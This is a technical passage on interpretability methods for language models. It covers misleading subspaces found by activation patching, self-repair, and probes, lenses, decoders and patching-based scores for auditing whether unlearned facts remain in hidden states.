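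They trained DAS with a slightly more flexible map than usual, adding an arbitrary invertible linear map on two of the coordinates after the rotation. With a rotation alone, a patch measures the difference between source and base along one direction and moves the base along the same direction. With the extra linear map, it can measure along one vector and move along another, as long as their dot product is 1. For example, if it measures along (1, 0.1) and moves along (0, 10), and source and base differ by (2, 0), the patch moves the base by (0, 20), so a difference along the first axis becomes a change ten times as large along the second.

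In Pythia 1B, this map made gender control the verb, while rotations alone had a weaker and less consistent effect. Sutter and colleagues also prove that suitable linear maps exist whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

Unlike the gender rule, the second example is a plausible hypothesis. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and researchers had suggested that it keeps track of whether to carry a one. If so, patching "no carry" into "The sum of 27 and 64 is" should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not find such a variable in this model, but the more flexible map could.

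Two further checks suggested that the model does not itself use the variable. The first moved hidden states around in the two-dimensional space found by the map. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, but the direction at right angles to it controlled whether the answer changed by ten. With a variable the model does use, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, prompts of each kind already lie in the region that produces their own answer. The second check deleted the two-dimensional subspace. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and deleting random subspaces of the same size gave an average of 99.1%. The map could also use the carry information to change the answer by numbers other than ten, which has nothing to do with carrying.

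These experiments patched the residual stream, so searching there is not enough to prevent this error. For example, a search for the Colosseum's city could combine a direction that separates ancient landmarks from modern ones with a direction that raises the logit of "Rome". Removing the nullspace part may not help either, because the model may well use the ancient-versus-modern direction for something else. The patched state can even be one that the model often produces from other prompts.

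### When a used subspace seems not to matter

Tests can also give a negative result for a subspace that the model uses. One reason is that later components can make up for a disabled one, which researchers call self-repair. Suppose one head adds 3 to the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome", and a later backup head adds 2.1 only when the first is disabled. Disabling the first head then lowers the logit difference by only 0.9. If the experimenter holds all the later components at their original activations, it drops by the full 3.

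GPT-2 has heads of this kind for the task about names. Makelov and colleagues think these heads help explain why patching the direction found by DAS had a larger effect than patching the direction computed from the three main name movers, since the DAS direction can reach other heads too. Self-repair also weakens some of the evidence against misleading subspaces. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy in the addition experiment may have fallen only slightly because other components made up for the deleted subspace. In Liu and Chen's test, limiting later neurons to their normal range may itself cause other components to compensate.

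A model may also hold the same information in more than one place. If a head has already copied "Paris" from "Tower" to "in" by layer 20, patching the hidden state at "Tower" in layer 25 may do nothing, even though the model used the information at that token in an earlier layer. For many facts, more than one set of layers is enough for recall, so a patch that misses one copy can fail. A failed patch is therefore evidence only about that subspace at that layer and token, when the rest of the model is free to respond to the change.

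### An ordered set of checks

The following checks are for a subspace that has passed the tests on held-out prompts and on other facts about the same subject. The first two need only a few more patches, while the later ones take more work.

1. Remove the nullspace part. In an MLP layer, discard the part of each direction that the layer's second matrix maps to zero, rescale the rest and patch again. In the residual stream, use the matrices of the heads that seem to read the fact. If most of the effect disappears, the patch depends on differences that these components do not pass on. A genuine direction can fail this test too, so failure is a reason for suspicion and does not settle the matter.

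2. Patch the whole component. If this does little although the subspace patch has a large effect, the component does not normally supply the city, and the patch has probably activated a dormant pathway. If neither patch does anything, a backup or another copy may be supplying the answer.

3. Find what writes to the subspace and what reads from it. For the Eiffel Tower, take the dot product of each earlier component's output at "Tower" with the direction, and compare the results for different landmarks. If no component writes different amounts for landmarks in different cities, the model does not use the direction to distinguish the cities. Then check whether the heads that attend from "in" to "Tower" respond to the direction and raise the logit of the right city. If nothing that normally takes part in recall reads it, the patch works by some other route.

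4. Repeat the search on an untrained model, with the same kind of map and the same amount of training. If it does about as well, the success comes from the search or from the position of the layer, and says little about what the model has learned. It is also worth training the search on a rule that the model has no reason to follow, such as one that links a landmark's age to its city. If that works on new landmarks, the map is flexible enough to join unrelated features.

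5. Measure divergence, both at the patch and in later layers. A large distance from natural states at the patch is not a failure, and a small one is not a pass. The more informative test is to keep later neurons within their normal range. If the patch then stops working, the new answer probably came from activity that the model does not normally produce, although self-repair can exaggerate the loss. If the patch still works, unusual combinations of normal activations remain possible, and no current test detects them reliably.

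## Reading a removed fact out of the hidden states

Patching starts from a fact the model states correctly and looks for changes that alter the answer. After unlearning, the model no longer gives the answer, but an experimenter can still run the model on the question, save its hidden states and try to read the answer from them.

### Unlearning and its benchmarks

Developers may need to remove information from a language model because a person has withdrawn consent to the use of their data, a text is under copyright, or the knowledge is dangerous. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) distinguishes exact from approximate unlearning. Exact unlearning means retraining the model from scratch without the unwanted data, which is infeasible for large language models. Approximate unlearning means changing the weights of the existing model.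 The forget set is the data whose influence should disappear, and the retain set is the data that the model should still know.

Exact unlearning would produce a retain-only model, which is trained on everything except the forget set. This model is the natural baseline because it shows how well a model can answer without having seen the data. For a famous fact, such as the Eiffel Tower's location, it is nearly impossible to build because every mention of the fact would have to be deleted from the training text before training again.

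The TOFU benchmark avoids this problem by using 200 fictitious authors, whom no model knows from its original training. Researchers fine-tune one model on questions and answers about all the authors and another on only the retain set. They then apply unlearning to the first model. In a common setting, the forget set has 400 question-answer pairs about 20 of the authors. The MUSE benchmark uses BBC news articles and material about Harry Potter. It tests whether a model can continue a passage word for word and whether it can answer questions about the content.

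Most of the methods below work on the model's output. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set, and gradient difference (GradDiff) combines this with ordinary training on the retain set. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) and its variant SimNPO train the model to give the original answers lower probability. RMU instead pushes the hidden states for the forget set away from their original values at chosen layers. Forget quality, a standard TOFU score, measures how closely the unlearned model's behaviour matches that of the retain-only model, so it does not directly measure hidden states.

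### Three senses of "recoverable"

A claim that a removed fact is still recoverable can mean any of the following:

1. A trained decoder can read the answer from the unlearned model's hidden states.
2. An intact model can use those hidden states. The Unlearning Depth Score tests this by activation patching.
3. The fact returns after further training. Relearning, as *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes it, tests whether fine-tuning brings the forgotten content back.

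A fact may be recoverable in one sense but not in another. For example, a decoder may detect a trace that the rest of the model doesn't use, and fine-tuning may repair a computation whose result no decoder could find beforehand.

### When the probe learns the answer itself

A linear probe gives each candidate answer $c$ a score $w_c \cdot h + b_c$, where $h$ is the hidden state, and predicts the answer with the highest score. The experimenter trains the weights $w_c$ and biases $b_c$ on hidden states for which the right answer is known.

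A probe has its own weights, so it can store facts too. Suppose an experimenter collects one hidden state for each of 100 landmarks, and each hidden state has 4,096 coordinates. A hundred vectors in a space that large are almost always linearly independent, so the probe's weights can be chosen to fit any assignment of cities to landmarks. The probe could therefore reach 100% accuracy on its training data even if the model had never been trained on text about the Eiffel Tower.

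Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to check whether a probe is just memorising a label for each word in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Their examples come from grammar, where a probe might learn that "walk" is a verb simply by recognising the word. To build a control task, the experimenter assigns each word a random label, uses that label wherever the word appears, and trains the same kind of probe on the new labels. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. On parts of speech, linear probes were about as accurate as small MLPs but more selective.

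*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) applies the same idea to geographical facts. It shuffles the right answers among the inputs, trains a probe on the shuffled data and averages the results over ten shuffles. If a probe that predicts a landmark's city scored 80% with the real cities and 70% with shuffled ones, most of its success would come from learning to tell the landmarks apart.

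Low selectivity can be misleading, however. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, about 20 points below its score on the real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Hidden states identify the word, and a probe that can identify the word can learn its label, even a random one. This contradicts the assumption behind control tasks that hidden states contain nothing relevant to random labels.

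A more direct remedy is to test the probe on new authors, as Huang and colleagues did with new cities. The probe will then miss any fact that the model stores in a way peculiar to one author. It might also still guess some facts from a name alone, such as the birthplace or language of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, one of TOFU's fictitious authors.

The retain-only model shows how much guessing achieves. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, put an unlearned model on a scale between the retain-only model and the original:

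$$\frac{A_{\text{unlearned}} - A_{\text{retain-only}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{retain-only}}},$$

where $A$ is the rate at which some reader finds the target. If the rates are 45% for the unlearned model, 20% for the retain-only model and 60% for the original, the result is $25/40 \approx 0.63$. Nearly two thirds of the readable information that came from the forget set is then still readable. Without the retain-only model, an experimenter would see only that the rate had fallen from 60% to 45%, and could not tell how much further it ought to fall.

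### What linear erasure guarantees

Even if every linear probe fails, the hidden states may still contain the fact. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for editing hidden states so that no linear predictor of a chosen property can do better than one that ignores the state. The paper proves that this holds exactly when the average hidden state is the same for every value of the property, so the states may still differ in other ways that reveal the fact.

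For two cities, the formula has a simple form. Let $\mu$ be the average of all the hidden states, $\delta$ the difference between the Paris average and the Rome average, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. LEACE then replaces a hidden state $x$ with

$$x - \frac{(\Sigma^{-1}\delta)\cdot(x-\mu)}{(\Sigma^{-1}\delta)\cdot\delta}\,\delta .$$

In a small example, two Paris landmarks have hidden states $(3, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, and two Rome landmarks have $(-1, 1)$ and $(-3, -1)$. The averages are $(2, 0)$ and $(-2, 0)$, so $\delta = (4, 0)$, and $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ is $(1, -1)$. For a state $(x_1, x_2)$, the formula subtracts $x_1 - x_2$ from the first coordinate, which makes it equal to the second. Each city then has one landmark at $(1, 1)$ and one at $(-1, -1)$, so nothing distinguishes Paris from Rome. Setting the first coordinate to zero would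 also make the averages equal, but the mean squared distance moved would be 5 instead of 4. LEACE always makes the smallest change by this measure.

The side effects can be small on real hidden states. After LEACE removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, a linear classifier could predict gender no better than chance. Accuracy at predicting each person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

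The erasure was complete in the four-landmark example because of how the hidden states were arranged. Suppose instead that the Paris landmarks are at $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, and the Rome landmarks are at $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. Both averages are $(0, 0)$, so LEACE changes nothing. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 for Paris and −1 for Rome, so a small MLP can recover the city by learning to compute that product.

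The guarantee applies to convex losses, such as the cross-entropy loss normally used to train probes, but not to accuracy. In the example, a linear rule that answers "Paris" whenever the two coordinates add up to more than 1 is still right for three of the four landmarks. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUROC, the probability that a reader gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one.

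In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) used ordinary training to make a feature nearly unreadable to a linear probe but still partly readable to a non-linear one. Their small network compresses 16 features into four numbers and reconstructs them. They trained it to stop outputting one feature, then continued training on the other 15 outputs only. A linear probe for the suppressed feature then had an AUROC of 0.508, where 0.5 is guessing, while a probe built from decision trees reached 0.718, down from 0.931 before the suppression. The remaining trace was fragile, because adding a small amount of random noise to the hidden state lowered the trees' AUROC to 0.506. Since this is a toy network, the result shows only that such traces can survive training, not that they are common in language models.

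Nobody has a non-linear counterpart of LEACE with the same guarantee. *LEACE* conjectures that blocking every non-linear reader without damaging the hidden states is intractable in general. In the worst case, the states could contain the information in encrypted form.

### The logit lens

Another way to keep a reader from learning the answer is to use one that needs no training, such as the logit lens. The logit lens multiplies a hidden state from an earlier layer by the model's own unembedding matrix, the kind of projection that Geva and colleagues used on "Iron Man".

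The logit lens works only if the earlier layer represents "Paris" in the same coordinates as the last layer. Suppose the unembedding matrix scores "Paris" along $(1, 0)$, but an earlier layer represents it as $(0, 1)$ and later layers turn $(0, 1)$ into $(1, 0)$. The logit lens gives "Paris" a score of $0$ at the earlier layer, even though later layers use the information stored there. Song and colleagues warn that unlearning may change these coordinates without removing the fact, so after unlearning, a failure of the logit lens is particularly weak evidence that the fact is gone.

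They use a variant called the Jacobian lens, which first multiplies the hidden state by a matrix $J$ that approximates what the later layers do. Each entry of $J$ records how much one coordinate of a later state changes when one coordinate of the earlier state changes slightly, averaged over ordinary text. In the example, $J$ maps $(0, 1)$ to $(1, 0)$, and "Paris" then gets a score of 1.

Song and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to 398 publicly available models produced from TOFU by eight unlearning methods. They asked questions that pointed to a forgotten author without giving the name, and kept only those where the model did not output the name. They counted a question as a success if any piece of the name was among the lens's top ten tokens at any of the chosen layers and positions. The success rate was higher than the retain-only model's for 85% of the unlearned models, and significantly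 higher for 73%. On the scale from 0 (retain-only) to 1 (original), the median was 0.69.

The criterion is lenient because a common piece of a name could reach the top ten by accident, but such accidents would occur with the retain-only model too. Refitting the lens after unlearning made little difference. The signal was also absent for similar authors whom the model had never seen. The main analysis tests for the author's name, not the answer to the question. It therefore shows that the model still connects the question with the author, but not whether it retains the author's birthplace.

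### A decoder trained to generate the answer

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, combine the logit lens with training. For each layer of an unlearned model, they proceed as follows:

1. They attach a decoder to the layer, starting from a copy of the model's own unembedding matrix. Before training, the decoder is therefore roughly a logit lens.
2. They train it on 80% of the forget set to predict each token of an answer from the hidden state at the previous position. Tokens of the question do not count towards the loss.
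3. They ask the remaining 20% of the questions. The decoder writes an answer of its own, token by token, and they score it against the right one.

They call this generative probing. They tested LLaMA2-7B, whose layers they number from 0 to 31, on MUSE's news articles. One question is in what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, and the right answer is 2005. The table shows the answers from the model's output and from the decoder at layer 28. It also gives two scores out of 100 for the model's output on the whole forget set, one for overlap with the true continuation of an article and one for recall of the keywords in the answers.

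| Method | Verbatim score | Knowledge score | Model's answer | Decoder's answer at layer 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 56.3 | 63.7 | | |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.3 | 2004 | 2005 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 42.3 | 2001 | 2005 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 47.1 | 2000 | 2005 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 40.1 | 2012 | "2 Silicon Valley techies" |

SAM is a version of NPO designed to resist relearning. PARS, a new method from Reisizadeh and colleagues, trains the model against decoders of this kind at several layers.

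Across the benchmarks, decoders generally recovered more of the removed content from the hidden states than appeared in the model's output. They recovered a significant amount of verbatim news text from several layers, even in models whose output reproduced almost none. On the knowledge questions, decoders at the final layers scored higher than the model's output for every unlearning method. On TOFU, almost all the methods left more of the answers readable in the hidden states than in the output. On WMDP, which covers hazardous biology, the outputs of models treated with GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO scored close to zero, but decoders still extracted substantial content.

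The verbatim results show the clearest gap between output and hidden states. On the knowledge questions, the models had not stopped giving the answers, since their scores fell only from 63.7 to between 40 and 47 in the table. When Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled repeatedly and measured the leakage expected within 64 answers, the scores for NPO, SAM and SimNPO rose to between 83 and 92. Some of that rise may be luck, because 64 guesses at a year will often include the right one, but an answer that turns up under repeated sampling is not strongly hidden.

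### Why generation finds more than multiple choice

Earlier tests suggested that RMU removes information from the hidden states as well. Its developers trained linear probes to answer WMDP's multiple-choice questions, and the probes did poorly at every layer. Generative probing suggested otherwise, recovering substantially more information from models trained with RMU than from those trained with NPO or SimNPO.

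Reisizadeh and colleagues attribute this to the format of the test. A model can fail a multiple-choice question just because it no longer ranks a few candidate tokens correctly at one position. When it writes the answer out, the hidden states at other positions may still make the right words more likely. A generative decoder uses a new hidden state for every token, and each correct token it writes becomes part of the input for the next one.

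The decoder has the same form as the unembedding matrix, so it is a linear reader of each hidden state, with the whole vocabulary as its possible answers. Its advantage therefore does not seem to come from non-linearity. The comparison with multiple choice is indirect, because the two tests differ in question format and scoring. Training both kinds of reader on the same questions would show how much of the difference comes from generation.

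It is also unclear how much the decoders learned from their training answers rather than read from the hidden states. A matrix that maps 4,096 coordinates to LLaMA2's 32,000 tokens has about 131 million weights, while the training part of MUSE's 100 knowledge questions has only 80 answers. The decoders are tested on other questions, so simply memorising those answers isn't enough. But the split seems to be by question, not by author, and TOFU has 20 questions about each forgotten author, so a decoder that has seen an author's genre in training could use it to guess the title of a book.

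Decoders for a retain-only model would show whether a decoder can produce the answers on its own, but Reisizadeh and colleagues report none. The layer 28 decoder failed on the PARS model, which is some evidence that a decoder cannot, though it is only one example. They also describe PARS's forgetting on TOFU as perfect, yet they report a score of 13.0, compared with 26.7 before unlearning and 15.6 for SimNPO.

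### A direction that the output ignores

Reisizadeh and colleagues also offer a theorem about how a fact can stay in the last hidden state without affecting the output. Take a model with two tokens, "Paris" and "Rome", and a hidden state with two coordinates $(x_1, x_2)$. Let the logits be

$$\mathrm{logit}(\text{Paris}) = x_1 + x_2, \qquad \mathrm{logit}(\text{Rome}) = -x_1 + x_2 .$$

Increasing $x_2$ adds the same amount to both logits, and softmax depends only on their difference, $2x_1$. Suppose $x_2$ is 3 for landmarks in Paris and −3 for landmarks in Rome, while $x_1$ is always 0.5. For a Paris landmark the logits are 3.5 and 2.5, and for a Rome landmark they are −2.5 and −3.5. The model gives "Paris" a probability of 73% in both cases, so you can't tell the landmark's city from the output, but you can still tell it from $x_2$.

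The theorem generalises this to directions that the output almost ignores. Let $v$ be a direction, and let $\varepsilon$ be the most that a step of length 1 along $v$ changes any logit, after subtracting a shift common to all of them. Let $\mu_S$ be the average position along $v$ of the hidden states whose answer is $S$. Individual states vary around this average with variance $\tau^2$. Under the theorem's assumptions, the output contains at most

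$$\varepsilon^2\, \mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

of information about the answer beyond what the prompt gives, while the hidden state contains at least

$$\frac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right).$$

The upper bound works as intended. In the example, $\varepsilon$ is 0, so the output contains no information. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.01, with the variance of 9, the output could contain at most 0.0013 bits of information.

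The lower bound is zero for facts, so it guarantees nothing. $N(\mu_S)$ is the entropy power, which measures how widely a continuous quantity is spread and equals the variance for a normal distribution. A quantity with finitely many possible values has no density, so its differential entropy is minus infinity, its entropy power is zero, and the bound becomes $\frac{1}{2}\log 1 = 0$. This happens with two cities, where $\mu_S$ is either 3 or −3. Yet if $\tau$ is 1 and the cities are equally likely, the sign of $x_2$ gives the wrong city only 0.13% of the time, so the hidden state contains at least 0.98 of the possible 1 bit. A longer list of answers doesn't raise the bound. Reisizadeh and colleagues define $S$ as a function of the response text, and the possible texts can be numbered, so $\mu_S$ never has a density.

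They also assume that the variation around $\mu_S$ is independent of the prompt, which is hard to reconcile with a real model, where the prompt determines the hidden state. The two-token example proves, without this assumption or the entropy power, that a fact can be readable from the hidden state even when the output doesn't reveal it.

The theorem does not show that unlearning methods create directions that shift every logit equally. In a real model, such directions will usually exist only approximately, because the unembedding matrix has tens of thousands of rows and only a few thousand columns. The theorem also covers only the last hidden state. After layer 28 of LLaMA2-7B, three more layers can overwrite the answer or leave it unused before the unembedding, which may be the simpler explanation for the decoder's success at that layer.

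### Separating removed from residual information

Goel and colleagues measure both what unlearning removed and what it left. They run each question through the model before and after unlearning, which gives two hidden states, $B$ (before) and $U$ (after). They then measure how much each state reveals about $Y$, which is whether the question belongs to the forget set. If half of the questions do, knowing $Y$ exactly provides 1 bit of information.

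Their method, partial information decomposition, splits the information about $Y$ in the original state into two parts:

$$I(Y; B) = I_{\text{removed}} + I_{\text{residual}} .$$

The residual part is available from both $B$ and $U$, and the removed part only from $B$. Estimating the residual part requires two linear classifiers, one trained on each model's final hidden layer to predict $Y$, with a penalty whenever their predictions differ. If $U$ reveals nothing about $Y$, its classifier can only give every question the same probability. The other classifier must match it, so the residual is zero however much information about $Y$ is in $B$. In general, the residual is the initial uncertainty about $Y$ minus the classifiers' average cross-entropy. With 1 bit of initial uncertainty and an average cross-entropy of 0.59 bits, the residual is 0.41 bits.

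The table shows Song and colleagues' results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU. The last column gives each method's median Jacobian lens score, where 0 matches the retain-only model and 1 matches the original.

| Method | Forget quality | Removed (bits) | Residual (bits) | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 | |
| GradDiff | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
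| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Retain-only model | 1.00 | | 0.002 | 0 |

Gemma and Qwen models gave the same ranking by residual information. The retain-only model serves as a control, and its near-zero result suggests that the wording of the questions does not reveal which ones belong to the forget set. SimNPO and RMU have almost the same forget quality, but SimNPO leaves nearly twice as much residual information. Across the three model families, residual information correlated with the success of later attacks on the unlearned models, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.71.

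The bit values are less reliable than the ranking. All the methods start from the same original model, so the removed and residual parts should add up to the same total for every method. For Llama, the total is 0.63 bits for gradient ascent but 0.89 for RMU. Goel and colleagues note that their residual estimate is a lower bound, but this would not explain the different totals if they calculated the removed part by subtraction.

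A more basic limitation is that $Y$ is membership in the forget set, not the answer to a question. An unlearned model might have lost an author's birthplace and still process questions about that author in an unusual way, because the unlearning procedure trained it to. A classifier could detect this difference, which could then be mistaken for residual knowledge. The retain-only model does not control for this because it never went through unlearning.

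Goel and colleagues also calculate a score for individual questions. If the two classifiers give probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ that a question belongs to the forget set, the score is $\frac{1}{2}(p_1 + p_2)(1 - |p_1 - p_2|)$. A question about one fictitious author's writing style had probabilities of 0.92 before unlearning and 0.85 after, for a score of 0.82. A question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's popular book went from 0.95 to 0.17, for a score of 0.12. Researchers can use the score to pick questions for closer study, but it doesn't measure whether the answer is readable from the hidden states.

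The best method differs between the last two columns of the table. RMU leaves the least residual information by the decomposition but has the highest score on the Jacobian lens. NPO is in the middle by the decomposition and level with the retain-only model on the lens. The two audits test for different information (membership or the author's name), read different layers and use different models. RMU may well disrupt the signal of membership in the final layer while leaving the author's name readable in earlier layers. So saying that RMU removes more than NPO means little without specifying how the hidden states were read.

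### What a positive and a negative reading license

If a decoder never saw the fact in training and recovers it better from the unlearned model than from a retain-only model (one trained without the fact), we can claim that the information is still present. One correct answer about a single fact is not enough, because a random guess among 20 plausible birthplaces is right 5% of the time. A more informative test compares the probability the decoder assigns to the right answer on the unlearned model with the probabilities it assigns on several retain-only models trained from different random seeds. A clear difference is enough to reject a claim of complete erasure, even if the unlearned model cannot use the information itself.

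If a reader fails to find the fact, this shows only that this kind of reader could not recover it at the layers and token positions examined. The result has little value unless the same reader recovers the fact from the original model, because the reader may simply be too weak. A non-linear probe may succeed where a linear one fails, as the decision trees did in the toy network, and a reader of membership may miss a fact that a reader of names recovers. The evidence is weakest when the developer used the same kind of reader during unlearning. PARS trains a model so that generative decoders fail at chosen layers, and an auditor should therefore test that model with a different reader and at layers the training did not target.

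## Testing whether a removed fact can still be used or comes back

A decoder may recover a removed fact from an unlearned model's hidden states by relying on traces that no language model would use. In a stricter test, the experimenter passes those hidden states to the original model, which can still produce the fact, and checks whether its later layers can turn them into the answer. Another test is to train the unlearned model a little further and see whether the answer returns.

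### The Unlearning Depth Score

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) turns the first test into a score between 0 and 1. Computing the score requires the original model, the unlearned model and a retain-only model. All three process the same text, a question about one of TOFU's fictitious authors followed by the right answer. Because the text includes the answer, a single run gives the probability of every answer token. The score uses only the tokens that carry the fact, such as "historical fiction" in an answer about an author's genre, since any model can predict the stock phrases around them.

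The first stage sets a baseline. The experimenter runs the original model but, at one layer $l$, replaces its hidden states with those of the retain-only model at the positions from which it predicts the fact's tokens. The retain-only model never learned the fact, so the right answer should become less likely. For a fact with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the loss is

$$\Delta^{\text{retain}}_l = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\log p_{\text{original}}(y_t) - \log p_{\text{patched at } l}(y_t)\Big).$$

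The second stage repeats this with the unlearned model's hidden states, which gives $\Delta^{\text{unlearned}}_l$. If the unlearned model retains no more of the fact than a model that never learned it, the two losses should be about equal. If the fact is intact, the second loss should be close to zero.

The score ignores layers where the baseline loss is 0.05 or less, because there the retain-only model's states are nearly as good as the original's. For each remaining layer, the erasure ratio is

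$$r_l = \frac{\Delta^{\text{unlearned}}_l}{\Delta^{\text{retain}}_l},$$

with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. The Unlearning Depth Score is the average of these ratios, weighted by the baseline losses:

$$\mathrm{UDS} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta^{\text{retain}}_l\, r_l}{\sum_l \Delta^{\text{retain}}_l}.$$

Suppose the baseline losses are 1.0 at one layer and 3.0 at another, and the unlearned model's states cause losses of 0.2 and 2.4. The ratios are 0.2 and 0.8, and the score is $(1.0 \times 0.2 + 3.0 \times 0.8)/4.0 = 0.65$. The second layer counts three times as much as the first because the original and retain-only models differ more there. A loss of 6.0 at the second layer would give a ratio of 2, which is capped at 1, so the score cannot distinguish thorough erasure from damage.

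To check the scale, Lee and colleagues scored models trained on only part of the forget set. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.153 when trained without 10% of the set and 0.496 when trained without half of it. With 8 billion parameters, the scores were 0.101 and 0.455.

One example shows why it helps to test hidden states by patching them into the original model. In a model trained to prefer "I don't know" to the right answer, the fact about historical fiction scored 0.801 with the logit lens, which suggests that most of it was gone. Its Unlearning Depth Score was only 0.209. At layer 13, the logit lens gave the answer an even lower probability for the unlearned model's state than for the retain-only model's. But patching the unlearned model's state into the original model caused a loss of only 0.299, compared with a baseline of 1.299. Unlearning had apparently changed how the state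 represented the genre, and the original model's later layers could still use it.

The score also varies between facts in the same model. One model had been fine-tuned to answer "I don't know" to every question about the forgotten authors. Its average score was 0.624 for questions with a yes-or-no answer, but below 0.05 for names, book titles and other kinds of answer. An average over the whole forget set can therefore be very different from the score for a particular fact.

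### How the score compares with other measures

Lee and colleagues compared 20 measures of unlearning on TOFU. To test faithfulness, they scored how well each measure separated 30 models trained on the forget set from 30 trained without it, where a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To test robustness, they started with 150 models unlearned by eight methods. For each measure, they kept the models that were still useful and that the measure classified as unlearned. They then either rounded these models' weights to 4 bits or trained the models on the forget set for one epoch. A robust measure should barely change after rounding, and after training it should change as much as it does when the retain-only model gets the same training. The table shows some of the results.

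| Measure | What it compares | Faithfulness | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning Depth Score | Effect of patched hidden states | 0.971 | 0.932 |
| Logit lens | Answer read from hidden states | 0.927 | 0.879 |
| Truth ratio | Probabilities of right and wrong answers | 0.947 | 0.379 |
| ROUGE | Wording of the generated answer | 0.722 | 0.333 |
| Centered kernel alignment | Overall geometry of hidden states | 0.648 | 0.026 |

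The Unlearning Depth Score did best on both tests, but the faithfulness result is more informative. Robustness rewards stability, and a measure that never changed would be perfectly stable without detecting anything. The faithfulness test is still easier than a real audit, because none of its 60 models had gone through unlearning. A threshold of 0.77 best separated the two groups. Lee and colleagues suggest using it to classify a model as erased, but it applies to a model's average score over about 400 questions, and they did not validate it for single facts. The comparison used only one benchmark and a 1-billion-parameter model.

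### What the patched states carry

The result is harder to interpret because the original model, which receives the patch, already knows the fact. *TULIP* raises this objection to earlier patching experiments, since the later layers of such a model may complete the fact themselves. In the Unlearning Depth Score, the patch changes only the positions that predict the answer, so attention heads in later layers can still look up the author's name at earlier tokens. The baseline accounts for some of this, because the same route is open when the retain-only model's states are patched in. But the unlearned model's states could also supply a cue that the retain-only model's states lack, such as which author the question is about, and the original model could then supply the genre.

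*TULIP* (2026) patches a state into a model that never saw the forget set. If that model gives the right answer, the fact must have come from the patched state. Past a certain boundary, this model could read out the answer as well as the original could, although the boundary's position varied widely between tokens. A failure is harder to interpret because the receiving model may lack a step that the original performs after the patched layer.

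Patching one model's states into another can also produce behaviour unlike that of either model. In one comparison in *Represented but misread* (2026), a base model scored 0.43 on the behaviour under study and its fine-tuned version scored −0.04. Patching the fine-tuned version's states into the base model at layer 12 gave −0.48, well below both. A large drop in score after a patch between models may therefore come from a mismatch between them rather than from the absence of the fact.

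The Unlearning Depth Score makes this problem worse because it replaces whole hidden states. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) notes that such a patch may transfer several properties at once. Suppose the original model's state is $(2, 1)$, where the first coordinate carries the author's genre and the second carries grammatical information. Unlearning changes the state to $(2, -3)$. The genre is intact, but a whole-state patch also copies the $-3$, which may make the right answer unlikely and so look like erasure. Patching only the first coordinate replaces 2 with 2, so the answer's probability doesn't change.

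Restricting the patch to a subspace that carries the genre would therefore connect the score more closely to one fact. But the patch could miss the genre if unlearning has moved it to a different direction. Suppose that the states have a third coordinate, which later layers can also read, and that unlearning changes $(2, 1, 0)$ to $(0, 1, 2)$. Patching only the first coordinate copies the 0, so the genre appears to be gone, while patching the whole state also copies the 2. Patching a learned subspace may also affect the output through a pathway that the original model doesn't normally use. Lee and colleagues compared four places to patch within a layer, but no subspaces. An experimenter could run both kinds of patch and, if the results disagree, look for damage or a change of direction.

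### Relearning some facts and testing the others

Relearning tests whether the unlearned model can itself be trained to answer again, whereas patching shows what an intact model can do with the unlearned model's states. Early relearning tests counted the training steps needed for the removed answers to return. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that such tests lack a reliable baseline. If an answer returns after 50 steps of training on it, the fact may still have been in the weights, or the training may have taught it again.

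They avoided this by dividing the removed facts into two groups, training the model on one and testing it on the other. The facts must be independent, so that learning the first group doesn't reveal the second. For example, learning when other events happened should not reveal whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the training makes the model answer questions from the second group correctly, the answers must already have been in its weights.

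The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. In each run, Deeb and Roger trained the unlearned model on 628 multiple-choice questions and tested it on 157 others. The facts learned in pretraining included the years of twentieth-century events and hazardous knowledge from a filtered version of WMDP. For these facts, the unlearned model's accuracy on the 157 questions returned to at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same training.

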